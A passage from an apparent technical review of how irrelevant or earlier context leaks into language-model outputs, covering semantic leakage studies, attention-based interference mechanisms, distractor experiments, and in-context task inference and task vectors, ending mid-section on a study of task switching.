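To check the automatic scores, two native English speakers who didn't know the purpose of the experiment compared 109 pairs of answers from each of two models. For each pair, they saw the concept and chose the answer more closely related to it, or "neither". Their choices gave a leak rate of 66.7% for Llama 3 70B Instruct, somewhat below the 71.2% to 77.3% from the automatic measures. Agreement between the two annotators, measured by Kendall's $\tau$ (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), was 0.68. Their agreement with BERTScore was only 0.39, so the automatic score is more reliable as an average than for a single pair. The annotators judged only whether an answer was related to the concept, not whether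 the concept's influence was undue.

Leakage also occurs in other languages and in longer answers. Human annotators found leak rates of 70.6% to 78.4% for GPT-4o with prompts in Chinese, Hebrew, and mixtures of each with English. When GPT-4o wrote stories about children with names like Coral or Melody, its leak rate was between 60.9% and 78.7%, depending on the measure. Coral, for example, lived by the sea and collected shells. GPT-4o also suggested blueberry pancakes when a user asked for a recipe for a blue pan.

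### Later tests

Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, ran the same 109 prompts on four small Qwen2.5 models. The leak rate, measured with BERTScore, rose from 69% at 0.5 billion parameters to 83% at 3 billion, then fell to 75% at 7 billion. But the 3-billion model often just repeated the prompt, for example by putting tangerine orange candles on a cake with tangerine orange icing. The smallest model sometimes wrote the same continuation whatever colour the prompt contained, so its lower leak rate may reflect a failure to use context at all rather than an ability to ignore irrelevant context.

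The gap between base and tuned models also looks less regular in later work. Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, put sentences such as "I lost my keys on the way here" before prompts such as "Her passion is". On their handwritten prompts, tuning raised the semantic leak rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 69% to 78% but lowered that of Llama 3.2 3B from 82% to 79%. They also measured how often the irrelevant sentence's emotional tone carried over to the output. When they told the tuned Llama 3.1 8B to ignore irrelevant information, this rate fell from 65% to 60% on one set of prompts but rose from 66% to 70% on another.

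The best evidence on more recent models comes from *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), in which Holtzman and West gave models a word such as "violin" and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then saw two stories and had to pick the one whose writer had received that word, so guessing would succeed 50% of the time. When the prompt only stated "Your word is 'X'", the second copy chose correctly 97% to 100% of the time for four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 78% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6. These results don't show undue influence, because a writer could reasonably take the word as a suggestion for the story.

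In the more telling condition, models were told to keep the word secret and not to hint at it. No story contained the word itself, but readers still picked the right story 78% of the time for Opus 4.6, 71% for Sonnet 4.6 and 79% for Llama 4. For GPT-5.4, they did so only 42% of the time, significantly below chance. Its stories still depended on the word, but in a way that led readers to pick the wrong story. With a stronger instruction to avoid all associations, readers also scored below chance for most of the other models. When told to hide "patience", for example, Opus 4.6 wrote about a man smashing plates and speeding down a highway.

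Leakage depended heavily on the task. Short jokes showed none, partly because Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. In five-paragraph essays on a free topic, only Llama 4 leaked clearly. A cleaning script leaves less room for choice than a story, so the rates for stories probably overstate how much leakage a script would show.

### When is the influence undue?

Some connections between a preference and a job are real. People who like animals are presumably more likely to be vets, so a model would be right to change its answer to reflect this. The leak rate would still count the change as leakage, because it compares the answer with the control and not with data about the world.

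Real correlations of this kind are probably too weak to explain the results. Suppose that 1% of all people have a job connected with yellow, and 2% of people who like yellow do. A model that sampled its answers in these proportions would have a leak rate of about 50.5%, if all other answers were equally close to "yellow" on average. The measured rates are mostly above 65%. At temperature zero, a tiny change in probability can flip the answer every time, which would exaggerate a weak correlation. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o leaked most at a temperature of 1.

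A harder objection is that language models learn from texts, where neighbouring sentences are usually related. Someone who writes "He likes yellow" just before naming a man's job may well be suggesting a connection. "Natural distributions" could mean the distribution of jobs among people or of sentences in texts, and an answer that is undue by the first standard can be ordinary by the second. Smilga similarly notes that leakage can help keep a text coherent.

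Running the control prompt repeatedly can rule out the possibility that the model would have answered "school bus driver" anyway, but it can't show whether the connection was justified.

Idioms and names provide a cleaner test because the word isn't used literally. When a prompt mentioned a green light for a project, GPT-3.5 described an unrelated envelope as bright green. Smilga wrote 60 prompts with such names and expressions, and their average BERTScore leak rate was 64%, compared with 74% for prompts in which an actual colour preceded an unrelated subject. So some leakage remains even where a real correlation is hard to imagine.

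Another approach is to attach the concept to a different person. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) used prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models, the newest of which was Gemini 2.5 Flash, still had leak rates above 50%, and four leaked more than they did when both sentences were about the same person. The models therefore weren't only building a consistent picture of one person, but they may have been building a consistent scene, since Henry and Michael appear in the same short text.

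Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with gender stereotypes, where an unjustified influence can do harm. They compared "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" with "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and asked for the person's likely gender. Walking past a shop is almost no evidence of gender, but it had 73% of the effect of shopping there. For concepts associated with women, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% in the control to 34.8%. The controls used a similar sentence with a neutral phrase, such as "Someone was walking down the street", so adding a sentence can't by itself explain the effect.

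### Word association and attention

The usual explanation is that models learn associations between words from their training data. "Yellow" and "school bus" often occur together, so "yellow" makes "school bus" more probable, even where the connection makes no sense. Terra Blevins, one of Gonen's co-authors, gives this explanation in an interview with Beeker in *Why and how AI chatbots are leaking our own information*. Blevins adds that something about training after the base stage seems to strengthen the effect. The explanation fits the examples well, but none of these studies traced a leaked answer back to particular training data.

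The semantic leakage study does not show that attention causes the leakage, because Gonen and colleagues looked only at outputs. The transformer architecture means that "yellow" can reach the position where the model writes the job only through self-attention, but this is equally true of every useful word in the prompt. The feed-forward networks could store the association itself, with attention merely carrying "yellow" forward. Finding out whether they do takes causal tests inside the model.

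Holtzman and West suggest that a model has to attend to a secret word to avoid it, and that this allows the word to leak into the output. In one experiment, they told the models to focus on a second word instead. For Llama 4, readers' success at identifying the real secret fell to 51%, while they identified the second word 71% of the time. This result fits the hypothesis, but it is only behavioural evidence.

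Image generators provide more direct evidence about attention. Asked for a cow and a horse, such a model may draw a horse with a cow's ears. Ventura, Toker and colleagues (2026), in *DeLeaker*, reduce this by changing attention scores while the model creates the image:

- In the early steps, the method finds the parts of the image that attend strongly to the word "cow" and those that attend strongly to "horse".
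- It then blocks attention from the cow's part of the image to the word "horse", and the reverse. Between the two parts of the image it blocks only unusually high scores, because the animals may need to interact.
- Finally, it strengthens the connection between each word and its own part of the image.

Ventura and colleagues tested the method on 1,130 images generated by the FLUX model that had visible leakage, and it reduced leakage more than the alternatives they tried. It also worked on a second model, SANA. The method changes attention scores directly, so the result is good evidence that attention contributes to leakage in these models.

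This evidence is only indirect for text. The cow and the horse both belong in the picture, and the error is that their features mix, whereas "yellow" is irrelevant to the man's job. An image model also refines the whole picture over many steps, which gives the method time to identify which part belongs to which animal. A language model writes one token after another, and the new answer has no separate regions for the old and new tasks.

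### From one task to two

None of the text experiments measures leakage from a finished task into a new one. Their prompts are short and contain a single request. Chen and colleagues kept theirs short because a long context contains many possible influences, and they leave longer contexts to future work. The effect could be weaker or stronger in a real session. Holtzman and West think a longer, richer prompt might hide a secret word among other influences. But an old session can repeat a word dozens of times, while a typical test prompt contains it once.

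The reporting and cleaning scripts could be turned into such a test. It would use two versions of the old session that are identical except that one calls the retailer's shops "branches" throughout, including in the code, and the other calls them "outlets". Both would end with the same new request, for a script to clean a different company's file with the columns "store_id", "sale_date" and "amount". After running each version 100 times, a researcher would count the cleaning scripts that contain "branch". If 12 did after the first version and 2 after the second, the old wording would have raised the frequency by 10 percentage points. Counting words also avoids the problems of similarity scores.

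The request has to mention a different company, because otherwise the model could reasonably keep using the old retailer's terms. The effect also depends on where the word appears. A comment about "branches" is harmless, but code that reads a "branch" column would fail because the new file has none.

A third condition would replace the old task with a single sentence about a retailer's branches, placed directly before the new request. If "branch" appeared in the output more often than after the full session, the old task's distance from the new request or its completion would have weakened the leakage. If it appeared less often, the repetition in the old session would be a likely reason.

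## How old material reaches the new answer inside the network

Old text can affect a new answer by at least three routes, all of which pass through self-attention:

- Competition: old tokens take attention weight from the relevant ones, so less of the relevant information arrives at the position where the model is writing.
- Copying: an attention head carries the content of an old token directly to that position, which makes the same word or a related one more probable.
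- Relay: old content first changes the vectors of the new request, and the answer then draws on the changed request.

If the cleaning script parses US dates as DD/MM/YYYY, the old session may have left "US" with too little weight, an attention head may have copied the old format into the new line, or the old rule may have altered how the model represents the new file. All three produce the same output, so comparing runs with and without the old session doesn't show which one occurred. To find out, researchers cut or repair individual connections inside the network and check whether the answer changes.

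### How a relay works

A relay needs at least two layers. Suppose the new request is "clean this US sales file" and the old date rule is still in the window. In a model with 28 layers, the relay could run as follows (the layer numbers are made up):

1. In layer 10, a head at the word "file" attends to the old rule and adds information about day-first dates to that word's residual stream.
2. In layers 10 to 13, the feed-forward networks build on the changed vector, so "file" now carries something like "file with British dates".
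3. In layer 14, the position where the model is about to write the date format attends to "file" and receives the day-first format along with the new request.
4. The remaining layers turn this into a high probability for "DD".

In this example, the writing position never attends to the old rule. Blocking that position's access to the old session in layer 14 would change nothing, because the information has already moved into the new request.

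The best causal evidence for a relay comes from models that answer questions about images. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, took questions that a single image answers and added as many as five distractor images, which don't help answer the question but may compete with the image that does. Five distractors lowered three models' accuracy by an average of 13.3 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, naming the right image in the prompt recovered only 18% of that model's lost accuracy, so choosing the wrong image explains little of the loss.

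Huynh and colleagues then blocked selected connections in layers 9 to 17 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-VL-7B by setting their attention mask entries to minus infinity. They did this for 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly without distractors but incorrectly with five, and for 4,118 that it answered correctly in both cases.

| Blocked connection | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken |
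|---|---|---|
| Distractor images to everything | 56% | 5% |
| Distractor images to all text | 47% | 5% |
| Everything earlier to image tokens | 10% | 57% |
| Distractor images to the answer position only | 3% | 2% |

Blocking the path from the distractors to the question and other text repaired almost as many answers as cutting the distractors off completely, while blocking their direct path to the answer repaired very few. Most of the interference in these layers therefore passed through the question and other text. This is consistent with the answer position attending most strongly to the question in layer 14. Blocking the path from the distractors to text in the last ten layers repaired only 5% to 13%, depending on the benchmark.

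This may not apply to an old text session. Even without distractors, the answer position in Qwen2.5-VL-7B gives only 3.6% of its attention to images and more than 90% to text, so visual information mostly has to travel through the text. A text model can attend to an old instruction directly. Images also have known boundaries, which makes them easier to block than the expired parts of an old session. Huynh and colleagues ran the blocking experiments on only one model.

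### Intrusion heads

A single irrelevant sentence can lower the score a language model gives the correct answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this with prompts such as "The capital of Germany is". Starting the prompt with "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently" lowered the logit of "Berlin", its raw score before the final softmax, by 2.3. If all other logits stayed the same, that would divide the odds of "Berlin" by about ten. They studied five base models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B.

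Some attention heads in these models copy from earlier tokens. When Kukreja and colleagues replaced one earlier token's value vector with another token's and left all attention weights unchanged, the output of certain heads shifted towards the replacement. But this copying doesn't explain why the correct answer lost support. Stopping eight such heads per model from attending to the irrelevant prefix changed the correct answer's logit by only −0.01 to +0.11.

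They then looked for heads that attend to the irrelevant prefix and whose direct contribution to the correct answer shrinks when the prefix is present. They call these intrusion heads. The information these heads took from the prefix promoted words from the prefix and had almost no direct effect on the correct answer. In GPT-2 XL, the contribution of 20 intrusion heads to the correct answer fell by 2.95, and 2.86 of that came from a smaller contribution from the question's positions. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the whole fall was less than 0.1. Much of the loss also appeared with neutral filler of the same length, so it doesn't depend entirely on what the irrelevant sentence is about.

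The prefix can reduce what the question's words contribute by taking some of their attention weight (competition) or by changing their vectors (relay). One experiment separated competition from copying by editing the output of intrusion heads, deleting the prefix's share to undo the copying and scaling up the remaining share to undo the competition. In GPT-2 XL with a prefix of about 100 tokens, deleting raised the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.156, scaling raised it by 0.139, and both together raised it by 0.277. Copying and competition in these heads therefore did about equal harm in that model. The combined edit made the correct answer slightly less probable in Llama-3.1-8B and had no clear effect in Qwen2.5-7B.

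Another experiment suggests that the prefix affects the answer indirectly, through the question's words. In the middle third of the layers, Kukreja and colleagues replaced what the attention heads added at the last position with what they had added without the prefix. This repair restored 41% to 90% of the correct answer's lost logit in four of the five models. In the fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, the short prefix raised that logit, and the repair had no clear effect with the long one. Blocking the same heads from attending to the prefix raised the logit by at most 0.17, and repairing the last position only in the early layers recovered no more than 12% in the other four models. These results leave the question's words, whose vectors the prefix had already changed, as the likeliest source of the damage. This inference goes beyond what Kukreja and colleagues claim. They also found that the vector at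 "Germany" kept its associations with Germany, so the prefix would have to change something else about the question.

Masking intrusion heads tests whether they do harm. Kukreja and colleagues used simple factual prompts to choose about ten of these heads per model, roughly 1% of all heads, and then blocked them from attending to the irrelevant text in four other tasks. On average, this recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to the irrelevant text. For example, adding one irrelevant sentence to maths problems cut Mistral-7B's accuracy from 66% to 38%, and the mask raised it to 51%. The average is somewhat uncertain because the recovery for a set of medical questions is 63% in the main results but 45% in an appendix that counts only settings with results for every intervention.

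Someone first has to mark the irrelevant positions, as with a mask between tasks. Kukreja and colleagues also didn't test code or multi-turn conversations.

### Length or similarity

If competition causes much of the harm, it matters whether any old text competes or only text that resembles what the model needs. Kukreja and colleagues tried irrelevant sentences about physics, about another country's geography, and about a different fact concerning the same country. All three kinds reduced support for the answer, but they give no figures, so we can't tell whether closer topics did more harm. The effect levelled off when the irrelevant text reached about 50 tokens.

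Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, varied the length and content of the context separately. Each context contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the code. The surrounding text was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or made of competing statements, which had the same form but other nouns and numbers. From 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was 96% to 100% with neutral text and 11% to 21% with competing statements. The competing statements reduced the probability of the correct code by a median factor of about 17 at 8,000 tokens, 51 at 16,000 and 117 at 32,000.

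The nouns in these tests came from a list of only 51, so many contexts contained a second statement about the river with a different code. These rival statements caused nearly all the loss in accuracy. Across five models and contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% without a rival and 25% to 52% with at least one. Part of this loss comes from the task's ambiguity, since even a perfect model would have to guess when there is no rule for choosing between the recorded codes. Guessing would divide the probability of the intended code by two with one rival and by six with five. In Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, the measured factors were about 4 and 26, so the rivals reduced the probability more than ambiguity alone would.

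Statements that shared only the form made almost no difference. Liu could test this only up to 2,048 tokens, because every context of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival.

Liu's results also cast doubt on an earlier way of measuring the effect of length. Du and colleagues hid filler from attention but kept the position numbers as if it were there, and accuracy still fell. When Liu did the same in the code task at 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 46 percentage points, but it didn't fall when the filler was visible. Hiding filler leaves a long gap in the position numbers that doesn't occur in training, so the method measures the effect of the gap as well as that of length. But visible neutral text can also lower accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, padding with visible whitespace to 4,096 tokens lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%.

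In the image experiments, Huynh and colleagues replaced the distractors with black images of the same size. Five black images lowered the score by 3.2 points, compared with 13.3 for five real ones, so roughly three quarters of the loss came from what the images showed.

### How little competing text it takes

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) kept the context length fixed and varied the share of hard distractors, which were Wikipedia passages on the question's topic that didn't contain the answer. The rest of the context was easy filler or random passages. As the share of hard distractors rose, accuracy fell steeply at first and then levelled off. For Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset, with a context of 128,000 tokens, the first 10% of hard distractors caused 58% of the total decline.

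The earlier formula for a relevant token's weight, extended to two kinds of distractor, produces a curve of this shape. Let $T$ be the number of distractor tokens and $p$ the share of them that is hard. Let the relevant passage lead easy tokens by $D_e$ and hard tokens by $D_h$. Leaving out the small contribution of the question and instructions, the weight on the relevant passage is

$$w(p)=\frac{1}{1+(1-p)\,T e^{-D_e}+p\,T e^{-D_h}}$$

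In the heads of Llama-3.1-8B that retrieve relevant passages, the difference $D_e-D_h$ averaged 5.83, so one hard token adds about 340 times as much to the softmax denominator as an easy one. When 10% of the distractor text is hard, that 10% accounts for 97% of the distractors' contribution to the denominator, and the relevant passage keeps only about 3% of the weight it had when all the distractor text was easy. Replacing the remaining 90% with hard text can't reduce the passage's weight by much more.

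The formula gives all hard tokens the same score, but real tokens' scores vary. It also describes attention, not accuracy. In the formula, nearly all of the decline in attention happens in the first 10%, while 58% of the decline in Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy happens there.

A filtering experiment shows that competition isn't the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues started with 131,000 tokens and removed text step by step. In one version, 80% of the distractor text was hard, and they removed hard passages. In the other, only 20% was hard, and they removed the random passages that made up the rest, so the amount of hard text stayed at about 26,000 tokens. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both versions as the text shrank to 47,000 tokens. But if random passages compete as weakly as easy filler, the formula predicts almost no gain from removing them. Removing hard passages had a clear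 advantage only at the end, when they made up about 3% of the distractor text.

So neutral text may be harmless in a clean context but harmful in one that already contains strong competitors. The tasks also differ, since Liu's models had to copy a number, while Gao's had to find an answer among passages of prose.

### The strongest distractor

With enough old tokens, one of them may match the current query very well by chance. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, use this to derive a bound on accuracy. They assume one relevant item whose score never exceeds $\gamma$, and $N$ distractors whose scores are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the relevant item's attention weight drops below a threshold $\rho$, accuracy is at most a base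 level $a_0$, such as the rate from guessing.

For $\rho=0.5$, the argument is short. A single distractor that scores above $\gamma$ is enough to push the relevant item's weight below one half. The chance that one distractor stays below $\gamma$ is $\Phi(\gamma/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the chance that all $N$ do is that number to the power $N$. Accuracy therefore satisfies

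$$A_N\le a_0+(1-a_0)\,\Phi(\gamma/\sigma)^N$$

If $\gamma$ is three standard deviations, the chance that no distractor exceeds it is 87% with 100 distractors and 26% with 1,000. To keep this chance from falling as the number of distractors $N$ increases, $\gamma$ has to grow at least as fast as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. This is a minimum because the calculation considers only the strongest distractor and ignores the weight spread over the others.

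Several of these assumptions fail for an old session. Its tokens aren't independent, since the reporting script repeats the same names and formats many times, so a hundred copies of one line don't give a hundred independent chances of a high score. A trained model may also give the relevant text a higher score when the context is longer. $N$ counts only distractors that could plausibly compete, so a researcher can't find it by counting tokens. Ghaffari and colleagues acknowledge that independent normal scores don't exactly describe real attention.

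Their own tests are small. GPT-4o retrieved a fact among similar decoys in all ten trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in eight of ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000 sentences. Every wrong answer was one of the decoys, which fits competition between similar facts, but the plateau at 80% doesn't fit a steady decline towards guessing.

In a second test, Ghaffari and colleagues kept the context at 300 records and about 20,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 answered every question correctly when the other records were unrelated or had names similar to the relevant record's, but only 88.9% when they shared its format. Similarity in wording therefore isn't a reliable measure of competition. The drop with shared formats differs from Liu's result for short contexts, perhaps because 300 records offer more competition than a 2,048-token context does.

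### What an attention map can show

An attention map shows how much weight each position gives to every other. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found heavy attention to distractors, especially when the model answered wrongly. Some of their distractors resembled an old session. Adding an unrelated chat history lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's average score over 11 datasets from 77.8 to 62.5.

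Liu found a similar relationship in 126,473 trials. The attention weight on the relevant statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while context length explained 2% to 8%. In trials without a rival statement, the attention weight explained only 2% to 10%. Liu calls the evidence predictive, not causal, because the attention and the loss come from the same run and Liu did not change the attention alone.

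The error could instead cause the attention to old material. Suppose the model has already mistakenly written a "branch" column into the cleaning script. When it writes the next lines, it may attend to "branch" in the old session because the word now matters to the new script. The map would show strong attention to old material next to an error, even though that attention came after the mistake. A hard question could also produce both a wrong answer and scattered attention.

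Changing the attention is a better test. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. Attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but predictions didn't reliably improve. GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model showed no significant benefit. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances but got worse at longer ones. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse, though only two runs support that result.

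This shows that more attention to a token doesn't necessarily improve a prediction. The bonus went to function words regardless of the task, so attention to relevant evidence may still matter. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions away, so the bonus may have had less effect at longer distances.

They also argue that a model's loss of attention over distance doesn't predict how well it retrieves facts, but their figures don't support this. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B kept the most attention relative to its starting level and retrieved best, followed on both measures by the smaller Llama model and then GPT-2. With only three models, which differ in many other ways, the comparison can't show whether attention loss predicts retrieval.

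An attention map also leaves out the value vectors, and by the middle layers the vector at a position no longer represents only the word there. So strong attention to "file" in the new request could deliver the old date format, as in the relay described earlier.

An attention map can therefore also make harmful old material look harmless. When Huynh and colleagues added five distractor images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell by 13.1 points, but the share of attention that the answer position gave to all images together rose only from 3.6% to 5.1%, mostly in the first four layers.

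## How a model infers the task and mixes two of them

The model can also pick up a procedure from an old session, as when the cleaning script groups and totals rows only because the reporting script did. This is called in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its context while its weights stay the same. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", it can answer "Yellow", although no instruction mentions colours. This ability can do harm when the examples come from a finished task.

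### Examples as evidence about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explain the ability as inference about a hidden concept. In their account, a single concept runs through each training document. A short biography, for example, usually goes from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the next word, the model has to infer which concept the document follows, and it can do the same with a prompt that lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". For a finite list of tasks, the prediction is

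$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\text{task}}P(\text{output}\mid\text{task},\text{prompt})\,P(\text{task}\mid\text{prompt})$$

A prompt that supports two tasks therefore produces a mixture of their answers.

Xie and colleagues prove, for a simplified family of artificial languages, that the right task comes to outweigh the others as examples accumulate. With $n$ examples, the weight of a wrong task is multiplied by about $e^{nr}$, where $r$ is the average log ratio of an example's probability under the wrong task to its probability under the right one. If $r$ is negative, the wrong task's weight shrinks exponentially. This requires the examples to distinguish the tasks by more than an error term, which arises because a list of separate examples doesn't look like a natural document.

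The proof assumes that all examples in the prompt share one task. A session with two tasks violates this assumption, and the exponential that normally makes the right task dominate quickly then favours the old one.

A model doesn't have to carry out this calculation explicitly. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the inference as "amortized", meaning that the model learns a procedure once in training and reuses it for every prompt. The mix of tasks in the training data acts as the prior, so how readily a model stops applying an old task should depend on how often tasks changed in the sequences it trained on.

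### Eight old examples and a switch

Suppose each example is three times as probable under its own task as under the other, and both tasks are equally probable at the start. After eight old examples, the odds favour the old task by $3^8$, or 6,561 to 1. A learner that assumes one fixed task divides these odds by three with each new example. It reaches even odds after eight new examples and favours the new task only from the ninth.

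Now suppose the learner expects the task to switch at this boundary with a probability of 1%. The odds against a switch are then only about 99 to 1, however sure the learner is of the old task. Four new examples favour the new task by 81 to 1, which leaves it slightly less likely than the old one. Five favour it by 243 to 1, which raises its probability to about 71%.

An explicit cue further reduces the number of new examples the model needs. If the words "new task" are 20 times as likely at a real switch as at a boundary without one, they lower the odds against a switch from 99 to 1 to about 5 to 1, and two new examples are enough.

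| Learner | New examples needed after 8 old ones | New examples needed after 100 old ones |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes one fixed task | 9 | 101 |
| Expects a switch at the boundary with probability 1% | 5 | 5 |
| Expects a switch with probability 1% and reads the cue | 2 | 2 |

If a learner expects even a small chance of a task switch, its evidence for the old task can't build up without limit, so the difference between this learner and one that expects no switch grows with the length of the old session.

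The learner doesn't need to be told where the boundary is. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) describes a method that allows for a change at every step, with a constant probability in the simplest case. If that probability is 1% and there are only these two tasks, four new examples are enough, because the learner's belief in the old task never grew as strong. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) describes gradual forgetting. Before each update, the learner raises its earlier belief to a power $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which pulls the odds towards even. With $\gamma=0.9$, it needs five new examples after eight old ones, the same number as the learner that expects a switch at the boundary. Counting the examples a model needs therefore can't show whether it has detected a switch or gradually discounted old evidence.

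A real request can be much stronger evidence than one of these examples. "Write a script to clean this file" may establish that the task is cleaning but still leave open which date format or structure the script should use.

### Task vectors

Does a model contain anything that corresponds to its belief about the task? Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that it often does. They extract and insert a task vector as follows:

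1. They give the model several examples of a task, followed by a dummy query such as "Plum →".
2. At a chosen middle layer, they copy the vector at the last arrow. The dummy query keeps information about the real query out of this vector.
3. They start a new run that contains only the real query, such as "Corn →", with no examples.
4. At the same layer, they replace the vector at the arrow with the copied one and let the model finish.

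Across 18 simple tasks and several models with up to 30 billion parameters, this preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models had with the examples in the prompt. Without examples or a vector, they reached only 10% to 20% of that accuracy. One vector therefore carried most of the task information the models needed.

Hendel and colleagues also tested conflicting tasks by showing a model examples of one task and inserting the vector of another. When the examples turned present-tense verbs into the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, the model produced the correct "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it followed the inserted vector 77% and 78% of the time. So the vector can outweigh examples that remain fully visible. In a real session, though, the model doesn't get a clean vector for the new task and has to compute its own from a context that contains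 both tasks.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the task vector is a linear combination of the preceding examples. If so, examples from the old task contribute to it unless the model gives them little or no weight.

A single vector doesn't capture every task. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024), a task vector worked well for a knowledge task, but in a categorisation task it left accuracy near the 50% expected from guessing. Hendel and colleagues' tasks were also simple and had one-token answers, unlike writing a script.

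### Two tasks at once

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, put examples of several tasks into one prompt in random order. In one set, the tasks were to add two numbers and write the sum in digits, in English, in French or in Spanish, with 20 examples of each. For the query "91 + 83", Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11. They call this task superposition and found it in GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B. In all four sets of tasks, the median probability was substantial for at least two tasks.

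The models also had biases that the examples don't explain. Llama-3 gave more probability to digits, Qwen gave more to English, and none of the models gave much to answers that required the last letter of a word. Within the Qwen-1.5 family, larger models generally put more of the correct answers among their most probable outputs, and their probabilities matched the proportions of the examples more closely.

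Superposition doesn't require training on mixed prompts. Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to retrieve one character from a string of eight, with only one retrieval task in each training prompt. They tested it on prompts that mixed examples of retrieving the second character with examples of retrieving the sixth. With equal numbers of each, the model gave each answer a probability of about 0.5, and the probabilities shifted with the proportion of examples.

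This fits a weighted mixture, but not a learner that assumes one fixed task. Suppose 30 of 50 examples belong to one task and 20 to the other, and each example favours its own task by 3 to 1. The fixed-task learner would give the majority task odds of $3^{10}$, or about 59,000 to 1. A model that weights each task by its share of the examples would give it only 60%. In such a model, the old task's weight would also fall slowly. After eight old examples, it would take 72 new ones to bring that weight down to 10%. But Xiong and colleagues shuffled their examples, so their results don't show what happens when all the old ones come first.

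They also compared task vectors in Llama-3 8B. For prompts with two tasks, the vectors lay roughly on the line between the vectors of the single tasks, at a point that depended on the tasks' proportions. This evidence is only visual. They projected the vectors onto two axes chosen to separate the tasks, and this projection can hide differences in other directions.

The interpolation test is stronger, because it changes the vector and measures the effect. For tasks $A$ and $B$ with task vectors $V_A$ and $V_B$, Xiong and colleagues computed

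$$V_\lambda=\lambda V_A+(1-\lambda)V_B$$

and inserted the result into runs without examples, using 100 queries for each value of $\lambda$. The model gave probability to both tasks' answers, so mixing two vectors is enough to produce superposition. It doesn't fully explain it, however. Compared with real mixed examples, the interpolated vectors left more probability on irrelevant answers, and the balance between the tasks followed $\lambda$ less regularly. When the tasks were translation into German and into Italian, irrelevant answers together received a large share, although the two correct ones were still usually the most probable.

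A model that gives some probability to both tasks rarely mixes them visibly in its text. Xiong and colleagues observe that once the model has written its first token, it tends to continue with only one of the tasks. If the old date format had a probability of 20% in the cleaning script, about one script in five would probably use it throughout, and the rest would look unaffected. A single correct script is therefore weak evidence that the old task has no influence.

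### A task state that comes and goes

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 models lists of questions and answers, with "Q:" before each question and "A:" before each answer. They then copied vectors from different positions into a run without examples. Vectors from the colon directly before an answer transferred the task. For most tasks, vectors from the other formatting marks almost never did, however many examples came before them. This complicates the picture, suggested by task vectors, that the model holds one task state and updates it as the session continues.

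Yet a simple linear classifier could tell which of 14 tasks the prompt contained from the vector at almost any formatting mark. Differences in vocabulary made this easier, but the classifier still did well at telling apart tasks with the same vocabulary. So the model encodes which task it is doing, but it doesn't form a representation that can make it perform the task until an answer is due.

More examples improved the transferable vector in 12 of the 14 tasks. In the other two, both counting tasks, 32 examples clearly improved the model's answers, but the vector recovered less than half of that accuracy. In prompts that asked for several different operations in a row, the vector from the colon usually carried only the first operation. Representations of the later operations formed at the commas before their answers.

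A session with two tasks may therefore have no single old state to clear. If the model assembles what it needs each time an answer is due, old material can enter again at any of these points, so a correct first line doesn't guarantee that the next function in the script will be free of it. This inference goes well beyond the short tasks in the study. Li and colleagues also copied only one token's vector at one layer at a time, so they could have missed a persistent state spread over many positions.

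### What *When Context Sticks* measured

*When Context Sticks* reports the most direct test of old examples followed by new ones. The researchers trained small GPT-2-style transformers, with 12 layers, to predict numbers. Each example was a pair of inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and an output that came from either a linear or a quadratic function:

$$y_{\text{lin}}=w_1x_1+w_2x_2\qquad\qquad y_{\text{quad}}=\frac{w_1x_1^2+w_2x_2^2}{\sqrt3}$$

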